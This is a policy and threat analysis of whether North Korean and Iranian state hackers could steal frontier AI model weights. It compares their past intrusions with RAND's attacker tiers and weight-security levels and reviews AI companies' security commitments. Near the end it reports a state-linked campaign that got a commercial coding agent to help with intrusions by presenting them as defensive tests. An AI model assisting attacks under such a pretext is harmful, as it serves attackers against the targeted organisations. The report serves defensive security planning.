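The closest precedent for weight theft is a break-in at South Korea's courts. In May 2024, South Korean police, prosecutors and intelligence officials reported that Lazarus had copied 1,014 gigabytes from the courts' network between January 2021 and February 2023. That is almost exactly one terabyte, the round figure used for the size of a frontier model. The hackers sent the data out through eight servers, four of them in South Korea. Investigators could identify only 4.7 gigabytes of it, less than half a percent, because the traces of the rest were gone.

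The theft averaged about 1.3 gigabytes a day over those two years, slow enough to go unnoticed in the traffic of a busy organisation. It shows that North Korean hackers can stay in a large network for two years and take a terabyte of data without anyone stopping them. But the courts monitored their network poorly, and a frontier AI company should do much better. A model that took two years to steal might also be no better than the free models available by then.

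In 2016, hackers took 235 gigabytes of data from a South Korean military data centre, including plans for a war with North Korea, according to Rhee Cheol-hee, a member of parliament who disclosed the theft a year later. About 80 percent of the material was still unidentified at that point. The military network was supposed to be separate from the internet, but a contractor had left the two connected after maintenance work. A similar mistake could expose model weights stored on an isolated network.

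In December 2023 police in Seoul said that Andariel had stolen about 1.2 terabytes of data from South Korean organisations, including defence firms working on anti-aircraft laser weapons. That total covers many victims, so it is weak evidence of how much the group could take from one. A 2024 US indictment described the theft of more than 30 gigabytes from an American defence contractor, much of it dating from 2010 or earlier. South Korea's intelligence service reported in the same year that North Korean hackers had broken into at least two makers of chip manufacturing equipment and taken product designs and photographs of their plants.

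North Korea's record also includes the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, an American film studio. The hackers used deceptive emails to get in, copied confidential files and published many of them. They claimed to have 100 terabytes of data, but nobody has confirmed that figure.

Public knowledge of these cases is less complete than the record of cryptocurrency theft. Cryptocurrency transfers are visible on a public ledger, but victims of spying may never discover it or may prefer not to disclose it. North Korea has therefore probably stolen more data than anyone outside the country has counted.

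### From wallets to weights

Of North Korea's skills in digital theft, getting into companies carries over most directly to stealing model weights. Recruiters approach AI engineers constantly, so a message about a job arouses little suspicion, and as Segal pointed out, coding interviews normally involve running unfamiliar code. An employee who later suspects something also has a reason to stay silent, since reporting it means admitting they looked for another job. According to MSMT, CryptoCore contacted more than 1,200 employees of cryptocurrency companies in 2024. The same effort directed at a handful of frontier AI developers would reach a good part of their technical staff.

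Like cryptocurrency exchanges, AI developers depend on outside companies for computing, software and contract labour. In April 2026, Anthropic offered its Claude Mythos model only to selected partners, but a group of outsiders gained access to it on the day it was announced. According to Recorded Future, they used the access of someone at a contractor and guessed the model's address from the names of earlier models. They appear to have been hobbyists, and they could use the model but not copy its weights. Recorded Future, which sells security intelligence and so has a commercial interest in stressing the danger, argues that North Korea has the strongest motive to reach AI models through contractors, false hires and suppliers. North Korea has already used false hires and suppliers many times to steal from other companies.

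Some protections for weights resemble the ones that failed at Bybit. Anthropic announced in 2025 that access to its weights would require authorisation from two people. This stops a single corrupt or deceived employee, but Bybit's approvers all made an honest mistake. A second approval adds little protection if hackers can tamper with the software employees use to approve requests.

Thefts from exchanges are a misleading guide to how likely any one AI company is to be robbed. Hundreds of companies hold cryptocurrency, and hackers who fail at one can try another, so the public record is largely a list of the companies whose defences failed. Only a few companies hold frontier weights. Binance is the most useful comparison because it was rich, had faced such attacks for years and knew that North Korea was targeting it. It said it had stopped 57 suspected North Korean threats in 2026. If those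 count as attempts like the one that succeeded, Binance stopped 98 percent of them and still lost $6.3 billion. Frontier developers may well have better security than Binance, but they too would have to stop every attempt for as long as the weights were worth stealing.

The comparison is much weaker once the thief is inside. A typical private key is 32 bytes long, so a 1 TB weight file is about 30 billion times larger. At Bybit and Binance the hackers do not seem to have needed to steal a key, because they sent in a small amount of code that got the companies' own systems to authorise the payments. Those thefts are therefore no evidence that TraderTraitor can take a huge file out of a guarded network. The court theft is some evidence that Lazarus can, but its target was much less well defended.

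A thief also has to get nearly all of a weight file, because a model with a large part of its weights missing will not work. An interrupted theft of records or drawings can still be useful. The court hackers could use whatever records they had when someone finally noticed, and Andariel can learn something from half a set of drawings.

Cryptocurrency thieves expect to be noticed, because the victim can see the money leave. They have to move it on before anyone freezes it, and TraderTraitor has become very good at this. Greig quotes figures from the tracing company Elliptic showing that the Binance money passed through about 12,000 wallets in around 40,000 transactions. Skill at laundering is useless for stealing weights, because the hackers must stay hidden until the copy is complete. Before the October theft, they had been inside the wallet developers' systems for nine days, about the time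 needed to copy a terabyte at 10 megabits a second. But staying hidden in a network is harder while sending data out of it for all nine days, and Binance had already caught them once, in June.

Being discovered after the theft would matter less to someone who stole model weights than to someone who stole cryptocurrency. Binance and its allies froze almost half of what Binance lost, but nobody could freeze weights already copied to a computer in Pyongyang.

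The payoff also differs, because a stolen model brings in no cash by itself. A team that spends a year trying to steal one is not robbing exchanges, and those thefts have been worth billions in 2026. North Korea would need a good reason to give up that income. Recorded Future suggests a reason unrelated to biology, which is that a better model could make North Korea's hackers 20 to 30 percent more productive. On the roughly $2 billion they stole in 2025, that gain would be worth $400 million to $600 million a year, if they could not get it from a model they already have.

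North Korean hackers could steal a model to help them rob banks, and a weapons institute could ask for a copy later. Kim would therefore not have to want a biological weapon to order the theft, which makes the argument about weapons a little stronger. It is uncertain whether the Reconnaissance General Bureau would share the model, and its own hackers would have first claim on the scarce computers able to run it.

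## Iran's cyber operations

Iranian hackers mostly spy on their government's enemies, embarrass them or damage their computers. They are less interested in stealing money than North Korea's hackers are. US prosecutors accuse Iranians of two campaigns that each took far more data than any confirmed North Korean theft. The better documented campaign took its data from thousands of professors' email accounts, which is very different from copying a single guarded file.

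### Two sponsors and their contractors

Most of these hackers work for either the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from Iran's regular army, or the Ministry of Intelligence and Security (MOIS), the main civilian intelligence agency. The IRGC has hackers in both its Intelligence Organization and its Cyber-Electronic Command, which have distinct missions, according to SentinelOne's *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape* (mid-2026). The US State Department has offered up to $10 million for information on Amir Yaryab, a senior official of the command, whom Al-Monitor profiles in *Who is Amir Yaryab, IRGC's cyber commander in US crosshairs?* (2026).

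As with North Korea, security companies use different names for the same groups. Governments have sometimes established who a group works for. American and British agencies, for example, identified MuddyWater as part of MOIS in *Iranian Government-Sponsored MuddyWater Actors Conducting Malicious Cyber Operations* (2022), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

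| Group | Other names | Sponsor | Main work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberAv3ngers | Shahid Kaveh Group, Bauxite | IRGC | Attacking industrial equipment and publicising the results |
| Nimbus Manticore | UNC1549 | IRGC | Spying on defence, aviation and telecommunications companies |
| MuddyWater | Boggy Serpens | MOIS | Spying on governments and on telecommunications, defence and energy companies |
| Handala | | MOIS | Wiping computers and leaking stolen files |
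| Lemon Sandstorm | Pioneer Kitten, UNC757 | Iranian state, agency unclear | Long intrusions, and some ransomware |

Private contractors carry out much of Iran's cyber activity. The Justice Department's *Seven Iranians Charged for Conducting Cyber Attacks Against U.S. Financial Sector* names two companies, ITSecTeam and Mersad, that worked for the IRGC and other parts of the Iranian government. In a later case, the department charged four Iranians over a cyber campaign against American companies. One of the four had also worked for an IRGC cyber unit.

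Contractors can also change sponsors. The Mabna Institute, a company in Tehran, did much of its hacking for the IRGC, according to US prosecutors. In August 2026 the US Treasury sanctioned a team that it said had hacked for MOIS since 2023, and four of the men it named had just been charged in the Mabna case. *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack* (Greig, 2026) quotes the Treasury as saying that some members put their own profits ahead of the ministry's operations. Several had allegedly hacked Iranian companies or stolen cryptocurrency from people in Iran.

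Hackers like these would be a risky choice for a secret theft. A contractor who stole a model's weights could keep a copy and sell it, much as the Mabna Institute allegedly sold the research papers it stole.

### Destruction

In August 2012 a program called Shamoon erased the data on about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company. American officials blamed Iran, which has specialised in wiping computers ever since.

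The attack on Albania's government in July 2022 is the most useful case for judging how well Iranian hackers can stay hidden. According to CISA's *Iranian State Actors Conduct Cyber Operations Against the Government of Albania* (2022), the hackers got in about 14 months before they used ransomware and a wiper to shut down websites and services. They entered through a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software that dated from 2019 and was among the most exploited of 2020, according to The Record. They took emails throughout 2021 and began to explore the rest of the network only in May 2022. Microsoft found at least four Iranian groups involved, SecurityWeek reports, so Iranian units can divide a long operation among themselves.

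The hackers revealed themselves when they destroyed data. They had kept their access for more than a year, but the network belonged to a small government that had left a well-known vulnerability unpatched. Hiding would be harder at a company that monitors its servers closely.

Since 2023 the IRGC's hackers have also attacked industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and turbines. The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy Systems* (2026) describes how CyberAv3ngers went from defacing the screens of whatever equipment it found online in late 2023 to methodically targeting devices from several manufacturers between February 2025 and August 2026. In the later campaign, the group connected to the devices with ordinary industrial protocols so that its traffic would not stand out. In October 2026 hackers tampered with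 refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets to spoil the food, an attack that researchers have linked to the same group.

American agencies warned about such attacks in the FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Security Boulevard's *Iranian Attackers Are Targeting U.S. Energy, Water Systems, Federal Agencies Say* (2026) reports that the agencies judged the hackers wanted to cause disruption inside the United States. It also attributes a March wiper attack on Stryker, an American medical technology company, to Handala. Greig also describes attacks on water systems in at least 12 states and the reported four-day shutdown of a small British power plant, which did not cut off anyone's electricity.

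Many of these controllers were reachable from the open internet and poorly secured, so taking them over is weak evidence of how the same hackers would do against a guarded network. It matters more that CyberAv3ngers learned to handle several unfamiliar kinds of equipment in 18 months. A group that can do this could presumably also learn how AI companies store their models, if ordered to.

### Leaks and influence

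Iranian hackers also steal files to publish them. The Justice Department has seized four websites that MOIS used for this and for threatening opponents abroad. Two carried Handala's name, and a third carried a version of "Homeland Justice", the name used by the hackers who attacked Albania. Other targets include Donald Trump's 2024 presidential campaign and the personal email account of the director of the FBI. The Soufan Center (2026), an American research organisation, cites the operation against the campaign as evidence of Iran's skill.

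These operations depend on deceiving individuals and then finding something embarrassing in their email. The deception would be useful against an AI company's staff, but an email account holds far less data than a weight file, and its owner rarely has a security team watching it. The hackers also want attention. CyberAv3ngers announces some attacks in advance and posts screenshots afterwards. Iranian operators have often exaggerated what they achieved, according to CU Times (2026), so their claims are poor evidence of their ability.

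An agency with this habit might publish a stolen model to humiliate an American company. That would cause serious harm, but of a different kind than if the state kept the model for its own weapons scientists.

### Thefts of data in bulk

In March 2018 US prosecutors charged nine people with running the Mabna Institute's thefts of data from universities. The Justice Department's *Nine Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* puts the total stolen at about 31.5 terabytes between 2013 and at least December 2017. A new indictment, which appears in Iran Watch's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026), added eight defendants and kept the same total, but the charges remain unproven.

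The hackers targeted more than 100,000 professors' accounts and got into about 8,000 of them. They used the stolen logins to download what those professors could read, such as journals, theses and electronic books. The victims included 322 universities, and the hackers took an average of about 100 gigabytes per university and less than 4 gigabytes per account. Downloading a few gigabytes of journal articles would look much like a professor's normal work, so the hackers never had to hide a single large transfer. The material was also meant to circulate widely among academics.

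Other Mabna intrusions come closer to weight theft. Prosecutors say that the group broke into dozens of companies, partly by trying common passwords on many accounts, and took mainly email. Several members allegedly took part in the 2017 hack of HBO, the American television company, and one of them then demanded about $6 million in Bitcoin. The hackers claimed to have 1.5 terabytes of HBO's data, which is about the size of a large weight file, but they may have exaggerated to get the ransom.

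The largest figure for stolen data comes from a 2020 case against two men from Hamedan. According to the Justice Department's *Two Iranian Nationals Charged in Cyber Theft Campaign Targeting Computer Systems*, they stole "hundreds of terabytes" in a campaign that began in 2013 or earlier. Their victims included a defence contractor, an aerospace company and several universities, and the stolen data included unpublished research and information about civilian nuclear technology. They sometimes worked for the Iranian government, and sold other data on the black market.

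Prosecutors announced a total for the whole campaign but no figures for individual victims. If just 1 percent of the data came from one network, that network lost at least two terabytes, and this case could be a better precedent than the university thefts. But the total could also be the sum of many small thefts, because some of the methods in the charges, such as recording keystrokes and setting accounts to forward every new email, collect small amounts of data from many people.

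The best public evidence of stealth inside one organisation is an intrusion that the security company Fortinet investigated at a critical infrastructure operator in the Middle East. According to The Hacker News (2025), hackers whose methods resembled those of Lemon Sandstorm used stolen credentials to log in through the victim's remote-access system in May 2023. They installed several backdoors so that losing one would not lock them out. From April 2024 they moved deeper, took selected emails and reached the systems that ran the victim's virtual machines. They crossed the barriers between parts of the network by passing their traffic through a chain of up to four relay programs.

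The victim had begun to push the attackers out by late November 2024, 18 months after the first confirmed entry. Fortinet also found signs that the attackers might have had access since May 2021, three and a half years earlier. They responded to the victim's efforts by installing more backdoors. After the victim removed them from its network in December, the attackers tried to return through known flaws in another product and by sending deceptive emails to 11 employees.

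A thief of model weights would have to cross internal barriers, because developers keep weights away from ordinary office computers. However, Fortinet found no evidence that these hackers had entered the separate network that controlled the industrial equipment, although they had scouted it extensively and reached systems next to it. They also made typing errors in their commands. Cisco Talos, the research arm of the American company Cisco, says that long unnoticed access is common among state hackers from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, so it does not put Iran ahead of the others.

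Espionage has continued through 2026. *Iran-linked hackers expand infrastructure across Europe and Middle East, report says* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes new servers belonging to Tortoiseshell, which spies on defence, aerospace and technology organisations. *Iranian Hacking Group Found Hosting C2 Infrastructure in the US* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the group Prince of Persia was controlling a stealthy worldwide campaign from servers in the United States. In November, researchers described another group, which used a reworked MuddyWater toolkit against targets in Cyprus and Saudi Arabia (The Hacker News, *Iran-Aligned Volant Manticore Uses IPFS-Based KuboShell Backdoor in Espionage Campaigns*, 2026). Much of the effort still goes into watching Iranians abroad. In September, Dutch, British and American agencies jointly warned of spyware aimed at dissidents and journalists and hidden in harmless-looking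 downloads (The Hague Insider, *Iran's secret war online*, 2026).

### What the fighting changed

During the June 2025 war with Israel, Iranian hackers took over Israeli security cameras to see where missiles had landed and adjust their aim, according to the Middle East Institute. The American and Israeli campaign that began on 28 February 2026 hit Iran's hackers. Iran's internet connectivity fell to between 1 and 4 percent of normal that morning, in large part because of the government's own blackout, according to CTech's *Palo Alto Networks*. On 4 March Israel's military said it had bombed Iran's cyber warfare headquarters in Tehran, though RANE (2026), a risk analysis company, could not tell how badly the headquarters was damaged. The dead included the deputy intelligence minister who had directed Handala.

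Analysts disagreed about how much this mattered. The security company CrowdStrike saw only "muted" retaliation from IRGC hackers, according to Space War. CSIS's *Demystifying Iranian Cyber Operations in the U.S.-Iran Conflict* also found less activity than expected and judged that Iran's capabilities had probably suffered. The Soufan Center agreed that the strikes had hurt some of the IRGC's best units but argued that Iran's decentralised system could survive the loss of its leaders. According to ASIS International, the British security company NCC Group found the capabilities weakened but still working, because the hackers already had access to foreign networks and used servers and front companies abroad.

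Events since then favour the second view. The lull described in the pessimistic assessments lasted only weeks. Handala kept operating after its director's death, and hackers switched to satellite connections, according to The Cipher Brief. The wiper attack on Stryker came within weeks of the first strikes, and the attacks on water systems, the British power plant and French supermarkets followed.

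A weight theft could survive such a lull, since the stolen file could sit on a rented server abroad until someone could transfer it to Iran. The war may have a larger effect on priorities, because commanders who want to disrupt American utilities and find targets for missiles have less reason to assign their best hackers to a year-long effort to steal a model.

### How well these skills fit a quiet theft

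Nimbus Manticore is probably the Iranian group best suited to stealing model weights. Check Point Research's *Fast and Furious* (2026) describes three campaigns it ran before, during and after the heaviest fighting. The group sent fake job offers to employees of aviation and software companies, much as North Korea's TraderTraitor does. During the war it built a new backdoor, apparently with help from AI, and hid it in a tampered Zoom installer that also installed the real program. The malware then took over Zoom's scheduled update task instead of creating a suspicious new one. In April the group set up a fake download page for a database tool and pushed it high in search results, which would expose programmers in particular.

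Check Point considers the group one of Iran's most sophisticated and thinks the war sped up its development. Recorded Future (2026), however, concluded in July that AI had made Iranian hackers more productive without fundamentally changing what they could do. The two views are compatible, because a better way into a company is only the first step in a theft. Check Point describes entry and remote control, but no large theft from a guarded system.

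Iranian hackers have usually broken in using stolen passwords or publicly known flaws. The strongest state groups also use zero-days, flaws that hackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski et al., 2026), Google's review of 2025, counted 90 zero-days in use that year and attributed at least ten to Chinese espionage groups. It attributed none to North Korea, down from five in 2024, yet North Korean hackers carried out the Bybit theft in 2025. A shortage of zero-days therefore matters less than it might seem. Charrier and colleagues also expect AI to speed up the search for such flaws, which could help Iran catch up.

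Iran's shorter record of attacks through software suppliers is a bigger disadvantage. The security company ESET reported in 2022 that the Iranian group Agrius had spread a wiper through an Israeli company's software for the diamond trade, but Iran has no known operation on the scale of North Korea's attacks on 3CX or Axios. Its hackers more often go through IT service providers that already have access to their customers' networks. SentinelOne counts this among the main Iranian risks and argues that the danger is less visible than public accounts suggest, because hackers can use the same access to spy now and sabotage later. Iran could, in principle, reach an AI developer the same way.

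Iran might also fail to keep a stolen model to itself. In 2019, Russian hackers took over some of Iran's hacking infrastructure and used it to enter networks that Iranian groups had already compromised, according to Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks.

Iran could plausibly break into a frontier developer's office network and stay there for months. Taking a terabyte of weights from closely monitored servers is much harder, and no confirmed Iranian operation comes as close to that as North Korea's two-year theft from the South Korean courts. Iran is therefore the less likely thief of the two. The difference in likelihood may be smaller than it appears, because Iran's conspicuous attacks dominate the public record and its best spies would have gone undetected.

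## Which attacker tier North Korea and Iran belong to

North Korea can probably run an operation at OC4, the fourth of RAND's five attacker tiers, but only occasionally, and its hackers lack some of the skills the tier assumes. Iran probably reaches OC4 less often. SL4 is therefore the right level of protection against both states, and the public evidence suggests that frontier developers are still below it.

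### Money, people and time

RAND offers its tier titles only as examples, and the tier definitions override them. The title of OC4, "Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions", could describe almost any government's hackers. But a government team that spends $500,000 and three months on a break-in is running an OC3 operation, even though OC3's title mentions only criminals and insiders.

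North Korea has enough money for OC4. RAND cites an allegation that it spends 10 to 20 percent of its military budget on cyber operations, or about $400 million to $800 million a year. The figure comes from a 2015 BBC report on a defector's warnings, so it is old and hard to check. Newer public estimates are mostly of hacker numbers or stolen money. South Korean officials estimated that there were about 8,400 hackers in 2024, up from 6,800 two years earlier, and this year's three largest thefts came to about $7 billion. These figures don't show what the government now spends on hacking, but it could clearly afford a $10 million operation.

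If each OC4 operation costs $10 million, the alleged budget would cover 40 to 80 a year, while RAND credits the top cyber nations with more than 100. North Korea must run far fewer than that budget would cover, because most of its hackers are stealing cryptocurrency or earning wages. An OC5 operation that cost $1 billion over four years would take roughly 30 to 60 percent of the alleged budget each year. Stolen cryptocurrency could now pay for that too. But an OC5 operation also requires expertise years ahead of public knowledge and access that a state has built up over decades, neither of which North Korea could buy quickly.

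The size of a theft is a poor guide to the attacker's tier. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) places a ransomware gang of about ten people at OC3, although the gang hopes for an average payment of only $100,000. TraderTraitor took 63,000 times as much from Binance, yet it stayed within the OC3 time limit by finishing in less than five months. The Bybit theft took about three weeks. Outsiders do not know how many people worked on either theft, but ten skilled hackers could have done everything the published accounts describe. The theft from South Korea's courts is better evidence of OC4, at least of the patience expected at that tier, because it lasted two years.

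Iran's budget is harder to estimate, and RAND's figures for state spending on hacking cover the United States, China and North Korea but not Iran. Iran's operations are better evidence of its tier. The attack on Albania's government and the intrusion that Fortinet investigated each lasted more than a year, which is longer than RAND allows for OC3, though the Albanian attack began with a flaw that any competent criminal could have used.

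| What OC4 assumes | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Easily | Probably |
| 100 people with mixed skills | Many hackers and false job applicants; few known spies in the United States | Hackers spread over two agencies and their contractors; more experience of running agents abroad |
| A year of work | Two years in the courts' network | 18 months or more in the network Fortinet investigated |
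| Legal cover | Complete at home; no embassy in the United States | The same |
| Intercepting communications | Little public evidence outside its own territory | Some at home; little public evidence elsewhere |
| Physical operations and hardware | Has killed abroad; no known tampering with a data centre | Has plotted kidnappings abroad; no known tampering with a data centre |

Both states fall short in the last two rows. North Korean agents killed Kim Jong Un's half-brother at Kuala Lumpur airport in 2017, and US prosecutors have accused Iranian intelligence officers of plotting to kidnap a journalist from New York. Both governments can therefore send people abroad to commit violence, but getting a device into a guarded server room, or altering a chip before it arrives there, requires quite different skills and more help from insiders.

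### Why one tier misleads

RAND's scale is cumulative, so an attacker at OC4 has all the abilities of attackers at OC1 to OC3. RAND acknowledges that this is a simplification, since attackers differ in funding, expertise, staff and infrastructure. North Korea fits the scale badly because it is very good at deceiving staff and compromising suppliers but has shown little ability to intercept foreign communications or tamper with hardware.

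Zhang avoids part of the problem by rating an attacker's money separately from its infrastructure. The top financial band starts at $10 million and includes both states and Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995 and spent about $69 million in today's money on making it. The cult's place in that band doesn't imply that it could hack like a government.

North Korea is best at deceiving staff, using exposed passwords and compromising software suppliers, but its success with these methods does not prove that it belongs in OC4. For their report on research secrets, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues asked experts which methods each tier could manage. The experts rated all three as feasible even for the amateurs in OC1, largely because these methods depend on the victim's mistakes.

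The scale and persistence of its hacking separate North Korea from an amateur. An amateur might fool one engineer, but could hardly keep up a campaign like CryptoCore's until the right engineer made a mistake.

How much North Korea's weaknesses matter depends on the defence. RAND notes that different kinds of attack can each provide a separate route to the weights, and a thief needs only one. Against a developer at SL3, North Korea could rely on deception and compromised suppliers, without using wiretaps or tampered chips. If the developer closed those routes with well-built SL4 protections, North Korea would have to use the methods it is worst at. It may therefore be an OC4 attacker against most companies today, but closer to OC3 against a company with those protections.

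The tiers also describe operations, so a state placed at OC4 will not necessarily mount an OC4 operation against any particular company. North Korea would have to decide that a model was worth one of its few large efforts. This helps defenders, because an attacker who makes fewer attempts is less likely to succeed. If SL4 stopped 90 percent of OC4 operations, a figure made up for illustration, three independent attempts would have a 27 percent chance of at least one success, and ten would have a 65 percent chance. RAND says only that SL4 would "likely" stop most of them, but the number of attempts would matter at any realistic figure.

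### What SL3 leaves open and SL4 adds

RAND's benchmark for SL3 already includes several measures that would hinder North Korea. The developer stores the weights in a few central places, lets staff use them only through software that makes copying difficult, and requires more than one person to approve sensitive actions. It also runs a program to catch malicious insiders and plants decoys for intruders. Someone hired under a false identity and given ordinary access would struggle to steal the weights.

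But much of this protection depends on software that an intruder might change. The Bybit hackers defeated a rule requiring several approvals by altering what the approvers saw. At SL4, RAND requires the developer to build the critical protections into specialised hardware rather than rely on software or general-purpose hardware. One is a physical limit on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, which would still work if hackers controlled every program on those machines. Another is confidential computing, in which a processor keeps the weights encrypted everywhere except inside a protected area, so someone who controls the rest of the machine cannot read them.

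SL4 also includes occasional tests of employees' integrity and a delay before some sensitive actions, so that reviewers have time to notice a false request. RAND wants the security team to have experience with intelligence agencies and to test its own defences by trying to steal the weights.

The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 30 percent chance of getting through each layer, its chance of getting through all of them would be 9 percent at SL3, 0.8 percent at SL4 and less than 0.01 percent at SL5. Real layers are rarely this independent. At Bybit, for example, the approvers all relied on the same screen, which showed them false information.

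RAND's experts disagreed about whether all this is necessary. Some thought the SL3 benchmark would stop every attacker. They argued most about the measures that would reduce productivity most, particularly limits on outgoing data. Supporters considered these limits extremely useful and easy to work with in practice, while opponents thought they would fail to stop thieves and would badly disrupt normal work. Because copying a terabyte takes a long time under a tight limit, the supporters' case is stronger where staff rarely need to move weights than for servers that answer customers all day.

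### Whether these states call for SL5

The additional measures in SL5 mostly address attacks that neither North Korea nor Iran has publicly shown it can carry out. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed description so far of what SL5 would require. The March 2026 draft comes from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from frontier developers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to.

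The draft describes a network with no connection to the outside world, in buildings that follow American standards for rooms holding secret intelligence. The rooms have no windows unless safety rules demand them, and shielding stops spies from reading data from stray radio signals. Inside the network, the weights sit in smaller enclosures that run only approved code. A physical limit on outgoing data is supposed to prevent theft even if every other protection fails. Because of this limit, staff must carry larger transfers between sites on encrypted drives. Two authorised people must be present in the secure areas at all times.

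SL5 depends partly on technology and powers that companies lack. For example, the security models of current commercial AI chips do not cover physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure whether private vetting can find a state's agents without government help. *AI Security Priorities* argues that only a government can provide SL5, and that companies have little commercial reason to pay for it because each further layer of security costs more while much of the benefit goes to the public.

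Thiergart and colleagues design for the top operations of the most capable states, not for the threat of North Korean biological weapons, and their main case is a company close to fully automating AI research. Their isolated network covers development, training and internal use. A model that serves the public cannot run entirely inside such a network, yet a copy of that kind of model might be enough for a weapons institute. Against North Korea and Iran, money would be better spent on SL4 for the machines that serve customers than on SL5 for those that do not.

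This judgement could be wrong if either state is much more capable than it appears. RAND warns that most of the top operations known to its government experts never became public, so a tally of detected attacks will underestimate the best attackers. China or Russia could also lend North Korea a tool or a human source. These possibilities justify some margin above SL4, but justifying the full cost of SL5 would take more evidence.

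### What the companies' policies cover

Most company policies on biological weapons focus on amateurs. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes an emerging agreement that a model becomes dangerous when it substantially reduces the expertise, time or resources a low-skilled person needs. The staff of a weak state program already have some training, so this threshold does not address them directly.

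Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a threshold of this kind for models that would help "low to medium resourced actors" do severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. For these models, the company recommends "Security Level 2+", meaning SL2 with added protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. Earlier versions recommended plain SL2, according to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an essay from the research organisation GovAI.

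Google DeepMind goes no higher because it considers the actors who would gain the most CBRN uplift unlikely to pose a serious threat of stealing weights, even at the OC3 level. This is plausible for most terrorist groups. But North Korea's hackers have operated at OC3 or above for years, so the argument is wrong for North Korea if the country's weapons scientists are among those who would gain the most.

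North Korea would fall outside the threshold if the company argued that a government with billions in stolen cryptocurrency is not a low- or medium-resourced actor. The framework has no separate threshold for helping a state's weapons program. The mistake is to assume that an actor who is weak in biology will also be weak in hacking. In North Korea, separate organisations handle biology and hacking, and the hackers can steal what the biologists lack.

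Two other points in the framework are more convincing. Google DeepMind says that its actual security may commonly exceed the recommended minimum. It also says that strong security has limited value when other companies protect equally capable models less well, since a thief can take one of those instead. This applies to North Korea as much as to any other attacker, and it supports a common standard across the industry. The company recommends SL4 for the whole field, but only for models that can fully automate the work of its own AI researchers.

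In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programs, and said that such models would require more than ASL-3, the set of safeguards it was then preparing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of attackers that ASL-3 covered, which included criminal gangs, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and employees. ASL-3 covered state-sponsored programs only if they used "broad-based and non-targeted techniques", which excludes an operation like the one against Binance, in which the hackers studied particular engineers for months.

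In May 2025 Anthropic also excluded sophisticated insiders, and any insider compromised by a state, from the attackers ASL-3 had to stop. Anthropic was frank about what it thought it could promise, but one of North Korea's favourite methods is to have programmers work under false identities, and they could easily fall into one of these groups.

Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, kept ASL-3 as a commitment but made SL4 a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, think the change weakens the company's promise about future security but doesn't reduce existing protection. They largely accept Anthropic's explanation that it would fall behind if it paid for safeguards its competitors didn't have. Anthropic has promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguards if the cost is similar, and by April it had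 started research projects on much stronger security.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies, including OpenAI. The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, requires stronger security for models that reach its "High" threshold, meaning they help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. The "Critical" threshold covers models that would let an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological or chemical weapon, and OpenAI would halt development at that point until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework lists types of security control but does not set them by RAND's tiers, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI expects to stop North Korea.

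Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* considers both states and other groups, and distinguishes high-skill from low-skill actors. It therefore allows for a low-skill state. The argument about North Korea depends on roughly that category, but only if "skill" means skill at making weapons rather than at hacking.

### Where developers are now

Public estimates of developers' current security are rough, because companies have good reason to keep the details secret. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that most frontier developers may already have the measures in the two lowest levels. ASL-3 is meant to protect against most OC3 attackers, but not the insiders who are hardest to stop, so it falls somewhat short of RAND's SL3. Google DeepMind's "2+" is in the same range. A fair guess is that the leading companies have all the measures in SL2 and a good part of those in SL3.

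Differences in security between AI companies may matter more than the average level, because a government that wanted help with biology could target the least protected of several companies whose models were good enough. It would have to attack a specific company only if it wanted the best model in the world. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers have committed to stopping criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment about security. They also cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

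### How AI tools move attackers up the scale

RAND drew up its tiers in 2024, when an operation's size depended mostly on how many people worked on it. The definitions still apply if machines do some of the work, because they describe operations as comparable in ability to ten, 100 or 1,000 people. Ten hackers whose AI agents let them do the work of 100 would count as OC4 in that respect.

AI has already begun to replace human labour in hacking campaigns. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes a campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 and confidently attributed to a group working for the Chinese state. The hackers built a system around a commercial coding agent and got the model to help by presenting the attacks as tests of a customer's defences. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. If AI did the same share of an OC4 operation, 10 to 20 people could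 do the work of 100. But the hackers succeeded against only a few of about 30 targets, and an OC4 operation includes work that a coding agent cannot do.

Neither North Korea nor Iran needs an American company's service for this. Moonshot released an open-weight model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. British and American government testers measured how well it could turn 41 recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. It scored 32 percent, compared with 24 percent for the best earlier open-weight model. The leading closed models did much better. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that the gap is real but narrowing.

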